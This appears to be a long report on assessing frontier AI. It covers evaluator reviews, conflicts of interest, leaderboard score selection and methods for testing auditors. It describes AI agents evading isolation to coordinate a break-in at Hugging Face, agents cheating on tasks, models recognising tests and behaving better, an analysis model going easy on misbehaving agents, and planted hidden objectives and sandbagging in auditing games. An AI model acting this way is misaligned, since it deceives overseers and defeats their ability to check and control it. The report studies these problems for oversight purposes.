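In all five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. A reviewer who approved everything would have the same record, so the agreement alone is little evidence of METR's rigour. Its criticisms are better evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in the report alone, and agreed only because more evidence had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and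 colleagues, 2025) presented METR's first review alongside an internal one, and both sets of reviewers accepted the level of risk while doubting parts of the argument.

### Where the comparison with detectors holds

Just as a teacher rarely finds out whether a flagged essay was AI-written, nobody finds out whether a "low" risk of catastrophe was in fact low. If nothing happens, the assessor may have been right or lucky. Suppose ten companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every year. The chance that all ten get through a decade safely is about 37%, compared with about 90% if the risk were a tenth as large. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only modest evidence for the lower figure, and the industry releases new models every few months.

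METR has itself used a quiet period as evidence. In its March review, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use. This inference is reasonable for misbehaviour that would show up often, but a few weeks of use provide little evidence about rare disasters.

Many evaluations don't have this problem. If a model has to write a program that passes a set of checks, anyone can see whether it did. The National Physical Laboratory could test facial recognition because it knew whose faces it was showing the system. The comparison with detectors is therefore closest for judgements about overall risk and how a company will behave, which are also the judgements readers most need help with.

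Test conditions affect evaluation results much as thresholds affect detector results. A model may do much better if the tester gives it more attempts, better software tools or a more carefully written prompt. The tester also has to decide what counts as success. In METR's four-company study, 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating, according to URIBurner. Counting those successes raises the score, and a reader who has only the score can't tell whether the tester counted them. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports often left out such details.

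Results go out of date in both markets. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's misalignment review appeared 14 weeks later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. In June, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was more promising than examining one model at its release. That would help with models that companies use internally and never release, but would still leave gaps between assessments.

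A single figure can mislead readers about an evaluation, as "99% accurate" did about detectors. METR often reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes about half the time. It summarises performance on a particular set of tasks, mostly in software, and two models with the same time horizon can be good at quite different things. Risk ratings combine even more information. Anthropic's "low" covers misalignment that the company knows about, misalignment it may have missed, and the reliability of several safeguards. If the rating changes from "very low" to "low", a reader cannot tell from the rating alone which of these got worse, or whether any did.

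### Where the comparison fails

Detector vendors sell to thousands of schools, few of which can test the product. By contrast, the few companies that build frontier models employ some of the people best qualified to judge an evaluation. If METR made a technical mistake about a model, its developer's staff would have a good chance of finding it. This should keep the standard of evaluations higher than that of early detectors.

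But those experts work for the party under assessment. A school that buys a detector relies on it, so it has good reason to want the errors found. A developer has a stronger reason to report a mistake that makes its model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe. The insurers, customers and governments that read the published report may have no more expertise than a school does. And an evaluator with so few possible clients has a strong reason to avoid losing one, even if that client provides only access and doesn't pay.

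The published reports give much more detail than a detector's score. A teacher who sees "40%" has no reasoning to assess. Anthropic set out its reasoning, so METR could reject much of it in May and still accept the conclusion. Readers can assess METR's reviews in the same way, at least where Anthropic has not removed the evidence.

Evaluators also risk their reputations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes signed their review, and METR is well known for a small number of closely read reports. If one of those reports were badly wrong, many people would know whom to blame. METR can also improve its reputation by finding problems, as it did in the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. But an evaluator's mistake about redacted material might never become known, which is a large part of Cotra's case for publishing the evidence.

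For a school, a false positive is usually worse than a missed AI essay, but wrongly passing a model that might help cause a catastrophe could be far worse than wrongly delaying it for a month. An evaluator of dangerous systems, unlike a detector vendor, should therefore usually accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers. That makes it more awkward that the developer, who bears most of the harm from a false alarm, also controls the evaluator's access to the model.

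The most important difference is that an AI model, unlike an essay, may behave differently when someone checks it. Students can run their essays through a humanizer beforehand, but the detector and the teacher then read the same text. A model may recognise a test from small signs, such as an artificial scenario, and behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo gave up its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of it, and in March METR (2026) warned that it might have weakened Anthropic's own test results for that model. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

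Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines a calculation that works for detectors tested on essays from 2019. Suppose a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees no misbehaviour. If the runs resemble real use, the true rate of misbehaviour is probably no higher than about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Now suppose the model recognises the test in nine runs out of ten, and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 runs are then informative, and the limit rises to about 1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs can set a limit. The tester can't easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything to show it.

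### Which lessons carry over

The detectors' errors do not show that evaluators of frontier models are often wrong. Liang and colleagues could measure how badly the detectors of 2023 performed because they knew that people had written the essays they tested. There is no comparable set of models whose true risk of catastrophe is known, so no one can calculate an error rate for METR's verdicts. Narrower checks are possible, such as giving an evaluator a model with a hidden fault. The attacks on companies' monitoring systems already work somewhat like this.

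As with detectors, it is important that other people can repeat tests of AI models. Researchers could tell good detectors from bad ones, whatever the vendors claimed, because anyone could buy a subscription and run their own texts through the software. Outsiders can also test the public version of an AI model, but they cannot test an unreleased model or a company's internal monitoring, and METR's most significant recent findings concern exactly these. When METR moved into Anthropic's offices, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. The nearest equivalent to the engineers who re-measured the chimneys in Gujarat would be a second evaluator that had the same access as METR and reached its own conclusion before seeing METR's.

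Verdicts also need conditions. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. This would suit METR's October verdict, which rests on the limits of the July models, so Anthropic should not be able to cite it for a more capable successor. It would have helped if detector vendors had likewise attached a version number and a date to every accuracy claim.

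Readers should also check whether the report states what the company removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR now has the right to publish such a statement, which is more than detector buyers got from vendors. The statement shows how much of the verdict rests on trust, though readers still can't check the missing evidence. A hospital shown an auditor's report on software like Pieces' could ask for much the same things: how many summaries the auditor checked, which version of the software wrote them, what counted as severe, and whether the company had any say in what the auditor left out.

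## Where do conflicts of interest arise in AI evaluation?

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from the result it reports. For example, an auditor that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to go easy on this year's client, although it may still do an honest job. In Gujarat, engineers repeated the auditors' measurements, so researchers could show that many of the reports were false. Hardly anyone repeats AI evaluations. Most of the known AI cases therefore show what the evaluator had to gain and what it disclosed, but not whether the conflict changed any result.

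### Fees, free computing and access

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the developers they assess. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges developers the market rate because it thinks evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo refuses contracts that tie payment to the result, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

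METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how much such free use can be worth. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

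The investigators took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work to analyse, many of them millions of words long, and could not have covered them in six days without AI. Credits that can be spent only on the investigation are a weaker temptation than $400,000 in cash. But several companies also give METR free access for its other research, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed this among the organisation's conflicting incentives.

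The credits also meant that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. They disclosed this and warned that their anecdotes might be too charitable to the agents. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would be a good check, but OpenAI would have to let a rival's model read its records.

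METR depends even more on access. As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR needs good working relationships with companies. They also say that knowing their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected "judgment calls" they made in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions. The footnote is direct evidence that the relationship influenced the writing, though not that it changed a finding, and readers can't tell which passages it affected.

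### Control over scope and publication

OpenAI decided that the inquiry would cover 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI added one of the seven questions the investigators answered, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. A company might prefer to blame a faulty test rather than its model. The question was still sensible, because an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

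OpenAI could redact almost anything that was not already public. The private version of the report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

OpenAI also did things that a company with something to hide would probably have avoided. It had planned a single two-day visit and provided about 285 records it had selected itself. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 records. It chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which made the sample much harder to skew.

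In an earlier case, OpenAI also controlled whether the public knew of its involvement. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, while other leading models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either.

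According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all except a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received shortly before the o3 announcement. However, the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

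None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and it had verbally agreed not to. But it had an opportunity to do so that its rivals lacked, and readers of the November announcement could not have known this.

Withholding 50 of the solutions helps only a little. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has, it would have to score below about 12% on the other 50 before the gap was clearly more than chance. Comparing the two scores could therefore reveal gross cheating but not a modest advantage. OpenAI also had the right to see the 50 problem statements, and a company with good mathematicians could work out some of the answers.

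### The Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a popular public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

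In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under assumed names and then published a score for only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

To see how much this might help, they entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish can benefit from noise. If each score has a margin of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 21 points too high.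 Skreta and Veldkamp described the same effect in credit ratings.

Arena also argued that the advantage fades because new users keep voting on a model after its release. It calculated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero with more votes. Singh and colleagues got much larger gains in a simulation, but their figures are less reliable. They report about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena also pointed out that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

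Companies usually test versions that really differ, so the gain from choosing the highest scorer may last. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena thinks it is good for developers to find their best model this way. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will choose the version Arena's voters prefer, even if it is no better at anything else. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result might not apply to the live leaderboard.

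The two sides also disagree about what Arena had disclosed. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about the option.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Singh and colleagues disclosed that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. Some of their disagreements are smaller than they look. Arena complained that the study put open models' share of the leaderboard's data at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but whose makers may not publish how they trained them. Together these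 make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues showed that private testing happened and that choosing among scores can raise a ranking. They could not see the other companies' private scores, so they could not say how much Meta or Google gained.

Arena promised to explain its testing rules more clearly. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. The study's first recommendation was to publish the discarded scores, but Arena did not promise to do this. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's response on social media did not address that recommendation. Bolton and colleagues' work on credit ratings also suggests this remedy.

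### Selling services to the companies under assessment

In September 2025, after the study by Singh and colleagues, Arena began selling detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). These sales cannot explain the testing policy the study examined, because the policy came first. But some of the companies Arena ranks are now its customers, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting them, though that does not mean any customer has bought a better rank.

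An evaluator that also does other work for a developer may end up checking its own work. Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath for OpenAI, and its list of contracts for 2026 includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit", also for OpenAI. Google DeepMind and xAI have also hired Epoch to evaluate models. Epoch publishes the list without the amounts and says most of its income comes from grants and donations. It has received almost $48 million since 2022 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, so it can probably afford to lose a developer's contract.

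Giving advice can create a conflict of interest even when the advice is free. METR developed an early method for developers to tie their safeguards to their models' measured abilities, and many companies adopted policies based on it. METR now assesses some of those companies. It earns no fee from their success, but any organisation may find it hard to admit that its own idea is working badly.

### Donors, shares and former employers

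The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier AI companies. It doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, though it is preparing some pilot audits. When AVERI launched, Fortune (2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Brundage names the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI, among its main donors. Several current and former employees of frontier AI companies also donated, though none of the current ones are executives. No donor provides most of the funding. Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

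The insurance firm could gain from AVERI's work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and many co-authors, including two of the firm's staff, recommends that governments require frontier AI companies to have explicit insurance for AI risks when they bid for public contracts. The recommendation may well be right, and an insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to want accurate audits, but it also has a reason to want more companies to need insurance. Brundage disclosed the funding from the start, so readers can take it into account.

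It is harder to tell what AI company employees who donate to AVERI want from it. An employee with shares might lose money if an audit delayed a model, but someone who donates to a group that campaigns for audits probably wants strict ones. METR used to accept donations from AI company employees if the donors weren't senior and the donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

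Evaluators can own shares too. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies because it expects these investments to do well when its research matters most. This is a sensible way to manage money, but Epoch could profit if its publications made investors more optimistic about AI. Epoch discloses the policy. At Apollo, anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it.

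People also move between developers and the organisations that check them. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and co-founded AVERI the next year, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* and his own account. Former employees may be loyal to their old company or hold a grudge against it, but they also know where to look for problems. Brundage says his time at OpenAI gave him useful practical experience. Moves from evaluators to developers could do more harm, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it now. Barnes writes that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff and that the companies' pay is rising very fast.

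### When a writing tool's owner buys a detector

In June 2026 Superhuman, formerly called Grammarly, announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero, an AI-text detector. Millions of people, including students, use Superhuman's writing software. Text edited with Grammarly's AI suggestions can trigger detectors. Superhuman would benefit if GPTZero flagged such text less often, but a school that forbids the suggestions would want GPTZero to flag it.

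The two companies presented the deal as bringing together a trusted writing tool and a trusted detector, but did not explain in the announcement how GPTZero would treat text edited with Grammarly. So far, the deal only gives GPTZero a motive to favor that text. Outsiders could test whether it does by editing the same essays with Grammarly and with a rival program, running both sets through GPTZero, and repeating the test with each new version. If GPTZero began to flag the rival's essays much more often than Grammarly's, schools would have good reason to ask why.

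### What each remedy would fix

Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Other rules are already in use at individual organisations or in financial auditing.

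| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers mistaking a dependent evaluator for an independent one | The conflict itself |
| Refusing cash | Dependence on the developer's fees | Dependence on access and free computing |
| Ban on owning shares | Profit from a favourable report through the share price | Hopes of a future job or contract |
| Cooling-off period | Moving straight from assessing a company to working for it | Jobs after the period ends |
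| Separating advice from audit | Checking one's own work, or a soft audit to win advisory work | Dependence on the audit fee |
| Publishing every result | Choosing the most flattering score | Control over what the evaluator tests |

Disclosure is the easiest of these, and it would have helped a lot in the FrontierMath case. If Epoch had named OpenAI in November 2024, readers could have asked, before seeing o3's score, who held the solutions, and the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part. But a reader who learns of a conflict still doesn't know how far to discount the result. Wijk and colleagues disclosed more than most evaluators do, and their readers still have to guess what they could have written if their relationship with OpenAI had been less careful.

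METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers, and its donors can keep it running if a developer is displeased. But that developer can still deny METR access for the next evaluation. An evaluator that charges fees, such as Apollo, faces the same risk and could also lose income. Only a right of access that developers can't withdraw would end this dependence on their permission, and a nonprofit can't create that right for itself.

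Rules on shares vary in strictness. Coefficient Giving, which funds both AVERI and Epoch, prohibits its staff from trading shares on a restricted list. A rule against trading may still let people keep shares they already own, whose value would rise or fall with the evaluation. Barring the people who lead an audit from owning shares in the audited company would be stricter. The ban should also cover shares in the company's rivals, since someone with a large stake in Anthropic could profit from a damaging report on OpenAI.

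Accounting has long separated advice from audit. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies whose accounts they audit. A similar rule for AI could stop a firm from designing a developer's safety tests and then certifying them. It would be harder to apply to a leaderboard, because its most useful product for a developer may be an explanation of why its model lost. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, takes a milder approach. It promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish.

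### Would strict rules leave enough experts?

The usual objection to strict rules is that they could leave auditors less able to find serious faults, because few people know enough to audit a frontier model and many of them learned at the companies that need auditing. AI companies pay partly in shares, so a ban on ownership could force a former employee to sell a large holding, which may not be possible at short notice if the company is private. A cooling-off period would make evaluators less attractive employers, because anyone who joined one would have to wait before taking a better-paid job at a developer. Barnes calls hiring the main limit on how much METR can do, and Brundage and colleagues regard the shortage of audit providers as one of the field's most urgent problems.

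The number of eligible auditors depends heavily on how broad the conflict-of-interest rules are. Suppose there are 100 qualified people, and 60 of them recently worked at one of five developers, 12 at each. A rule that disqualified all 60 would leave 40 auditors. If people were barred only from auditing their own former employer, each developer would still have 88 to choose from. The narrower rule seems reasonable for past jobs, but less so for shares, because someone who owns shares in one developer also has a financial interest in how its rivals do.

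Rules can also depend on a person's role. A former OpenAI engineer could disclose the connection and explain to an audit team how the company trains its models, while someone else led the audit and decided what to conclude. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise use subcontractors or form consortia, which would make it easier to separate these roles. If only the conflicted expert understands the evidence, though, the leader may have to accept that expert's opinion.

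With more money, evaluation organizations could match more of what developers pay. They could then hire people who would otherwise go to a developer, and compensate them for shares they had to sell or jobs they had to postpone. Donors already pay for some of this at METR. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund as in the Gujarat experiment, could pay for more of it without letting any one company choose who gets the money.

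## How can assurance tools and evaluators themselves be tested?

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still be bad at its job. The most direct way to check its competence is to give it cases whose answers someone else already knows. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has long tested face recognition software this way. In its 2006 test, programs had to match photographs their developers had never seen.

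### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software compares two photographs and scores how alike the faces are. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats them as the same person. A false match occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of the same person.

NIST keeps its test photographs secret. They include visa photos, mugshots, selfies and webcam images, and NIST runs each facial recognition program millions of times, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Developers get a few images, but only to check that their software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on their own.

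Developers entering NIST's face recognition test must submit a finished program. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the program may not learn from the test photographs or contact a server. If NIST catches a program trying to contact one, it will stop all of that developer's tests and delete the developer's reports. Customers almost always use such software as shipped, so a fixed program resembles real use. Most AI detectors run on the vendor's own computers, so a similar test would need vendors to supply a copy, or at least to promise not to change the product during the test.

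NIST then sets each program's threshold so that all of them make false matches at the same rate, and compares how many true matches they miss. Jabarian and Imas's policy cap for AI detectors works the same way. By March 2026, NIST was comparing more than 350 programs at a common false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

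A single error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a face recognition program makes one false match in 10,000 comparisons overall, and half the comparisons are between men and half are between women. If the rate for men is 0.2 in 10,000, the rate for women must be 1.8, nine times as high. NIST therefore publishes results by sex, age and region of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares photographs of two people who share all three, which is a harder test than comparing people at random.

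In 2019 NIST ran nearly 200 face recognition programs on more than 18 million images. Many made significantly more false matches for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia than for Eastern Europeans, and more for women than for men. An annex, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), plots estimates of false non-matches for 24 countries of birth, each with a vertical line through it, which usually shows a margin of error. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that there were still differences between groups.

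Developers cannot enter NIST's face recognition test anonymously. Under the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), they can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives their software. After that, NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name, so a developer cannot enter several versions and reveal only the best score, as some companies did on Arena's leaderboard. NIST also reissues the comparison whenever a new program completes the test.

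The rules leave one large gap because they let a developer submit a program it does not sell. A good result therefore shows what the developer can build, but the buyer still has to ask whether the product contains the version that was tested. NIST requires anyone who cites its results to state that they are not an endorsement.

### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision made face recognition software for home security systems and touch panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias", and the company told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market. It submitted the software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023.

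In its December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC compared IntelliVision's claims with NIST's published results. None of the company's programs was among the best 100 for false non-matches as of December 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on pictures of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those pictures, although it advertised "millions of faces".

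NIST's results were more useful against some of IntelliVision's claims than others. The FTC alleged outright that the claim of market-leading accuracy was false or misleading, and a ranking can show that. It alleged that the claims about bias were either false or misleading, or that IntelliVision had lacked evidence for them. To challenge the company's claim that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video, the FTC cited no NIST results and relied on the weakness of the company's own testing.

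A developer can send NIST its best program, so a poor result is stronger evidence against an advertising claim than a good result is for it. But the results can only expose a false claim if somebody compares them with the advertising. IntelliVision first entered the test in 2019 and kept claiming zero bias for more than four years afterwards. The firms that built its software into their products could have looked up the results, but a family buying a burglar alarm probably did not know whose software it contained.

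Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and that the FTC made the order final in January 2025. For 20 years, the company may not make claims about accuracy or bias without "competent and reliable testing". Under the FTC's order, it must record the method, the results, and how many images and people each test included. It can do this testing itself and does not have to take part in NIST's. Each violation could cost it up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

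### NIST's test of AI-text detectors

NIST started a similar programme for AI-written text in April 2024. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, describe the first results. Some teams built generators, which wrote summaries of news articles in at most 250 words. Other teams built detectors, which had to tell these summaries from ones that people had written. NIST added summaries by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of the 172 organisations and other entrants that registered, only 14 organisations took part, and the number of detector teams fell with each round:

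| Round | Detector teams | Entries | AI summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 160 | 1,503 | 180 |

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some detectors did very well against nearly all the generators, but some generators produced text that most detectors missed. In the third round, one team's only entry had an AUC of at least 0.996 against 26 of the roughly 50 sets of AI summaries. Another team's entry had an AUC of 0.008 against one set, so it almost always rated the AI summaries as more human than the human-written ones.

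The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every AI text 0.98 and every human text 0.97 would have a perfect AUC, but a teacher who flagged every text scoring above 0.5 would flag all the human texts too. Iyer and colleagues therefore also published Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each score and the correct label (1 for AI, 0 for human). A human text with a score of 0.97 has a squared gap of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. Many entries that ranked texts well had poor Brier scores.

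Buyers can learn much less from this pilot than from the face recognition tests, because NIST identifies the teams only by codes. The team with the excellent single entry is "b3cd9", and outsiders cannot tell whether its detector is on sale. The detector's results are consistent with it having confidently misjudged one human summary out of 180. One error in 180 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of around 3%, so the test could not have confirmed the rates that vendors advertise. NIST also reported how many AI texts each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for a school. None of the texts mixed human and AI writing.

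Iyer and colleagues found that AUC scores generally rose from round to round and took this as a sign that detectors were improving. They may be right, but scores could also have risen because five of the eleven teams had left by the third round and each later round reused AI summaries from the one before. One team made 92 entries in the third round alone, so its best score is probably too high, for the same reason as scores on Arena's leaderboard.

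A second text challenge, NIST's *GenAI*, opened for registration in March 2026. Detectors must now also predict what share of the public would believe a text's main message. NIST planned a practice run for September and October but had set no dates for the scored phases.

Government testing of deepfake detectors, which look for AI-made images, video and audio, is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 NIST launched a challenge on image watermarks, the hidden signals that mark a picture as AI-made, but still listed its image and audio detection challenges as upcoming. The British government held a four-day Deepfake Detection Challenge in early 2026, which Microsoft hosted and more than 350 people attended. The government said it planned to develop a common way to evaluate detection tools, but its announcement gave no error rates for named products.

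### Proficiency tests

Testing laboratories also need to show that their own results are right. In a proficiency test, an organiser prepares identical samples whose contents it knows and sends them to many laboratories. It then scores each laboratory by dividing the difference between its answer and the true value by the scheme's acceptable error. Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the acceptable error is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 11.2 scores 2.4. Most schemes accept scores up to 2, treat those between 2 and 3 as a warning, and fail anything higher.

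US law requires medical laboratories to take proficiency tests. For most kinds of analysis, they receive five samples three times a year and must get at least four of the five right each time. They must handle the samples as they would a patient's. Otherwise, a laboratory could assign its best technician to the test samples and someone less careful to the patients' samples. Laboratories also may not discuss their results with each other before the deadline for reporting them.

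A good set of samples for testing a laboratory includes healthy ones. A laboratory that reported disease in every sample would find every real case, so only its false positives would show that something was wrong.

### Auditing games

The closest thing to a proficiency test for AI auditors is an auditing game, in which organisers plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model also tended not to reveal this aim when asked.

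Four teams that knew nothing about the model's hidden aim had up to three days to investigate. Three could examine the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour, and used a method that breaks its internal activity into parts a person can interpret.

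Three successes out of three is a small sample. If each team had only a 37% chance of finding the flaw, all three would still succeed in about one game out of twenty. The fourth team also had different people, so the game does not prove that access made the difference, though it very plausibly did. If so, the result is worrying for real evaluations, because Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the same kind of access as the fourth team.

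Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task, as it described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so the benchmark mainly compares auditing methods. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent find more of the planted behaviours. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the organisers had planted them. It did better on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than on those that had learned it from example conversations. An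 auditor's hit rate therefore depends partly on the organisers' methods, and two auditors' rates are comparable only if they examined the same models.

Both studies measure missed flaws much better than false alarms, because an auditor in such a game expects to find something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, included sound models as well as flawed ones. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did but could not do so reliably. The most promising method was to train each model briefly on a correct answer and see whether its performance jumped, but some sound models also improved and so appeared to be sandbagging.

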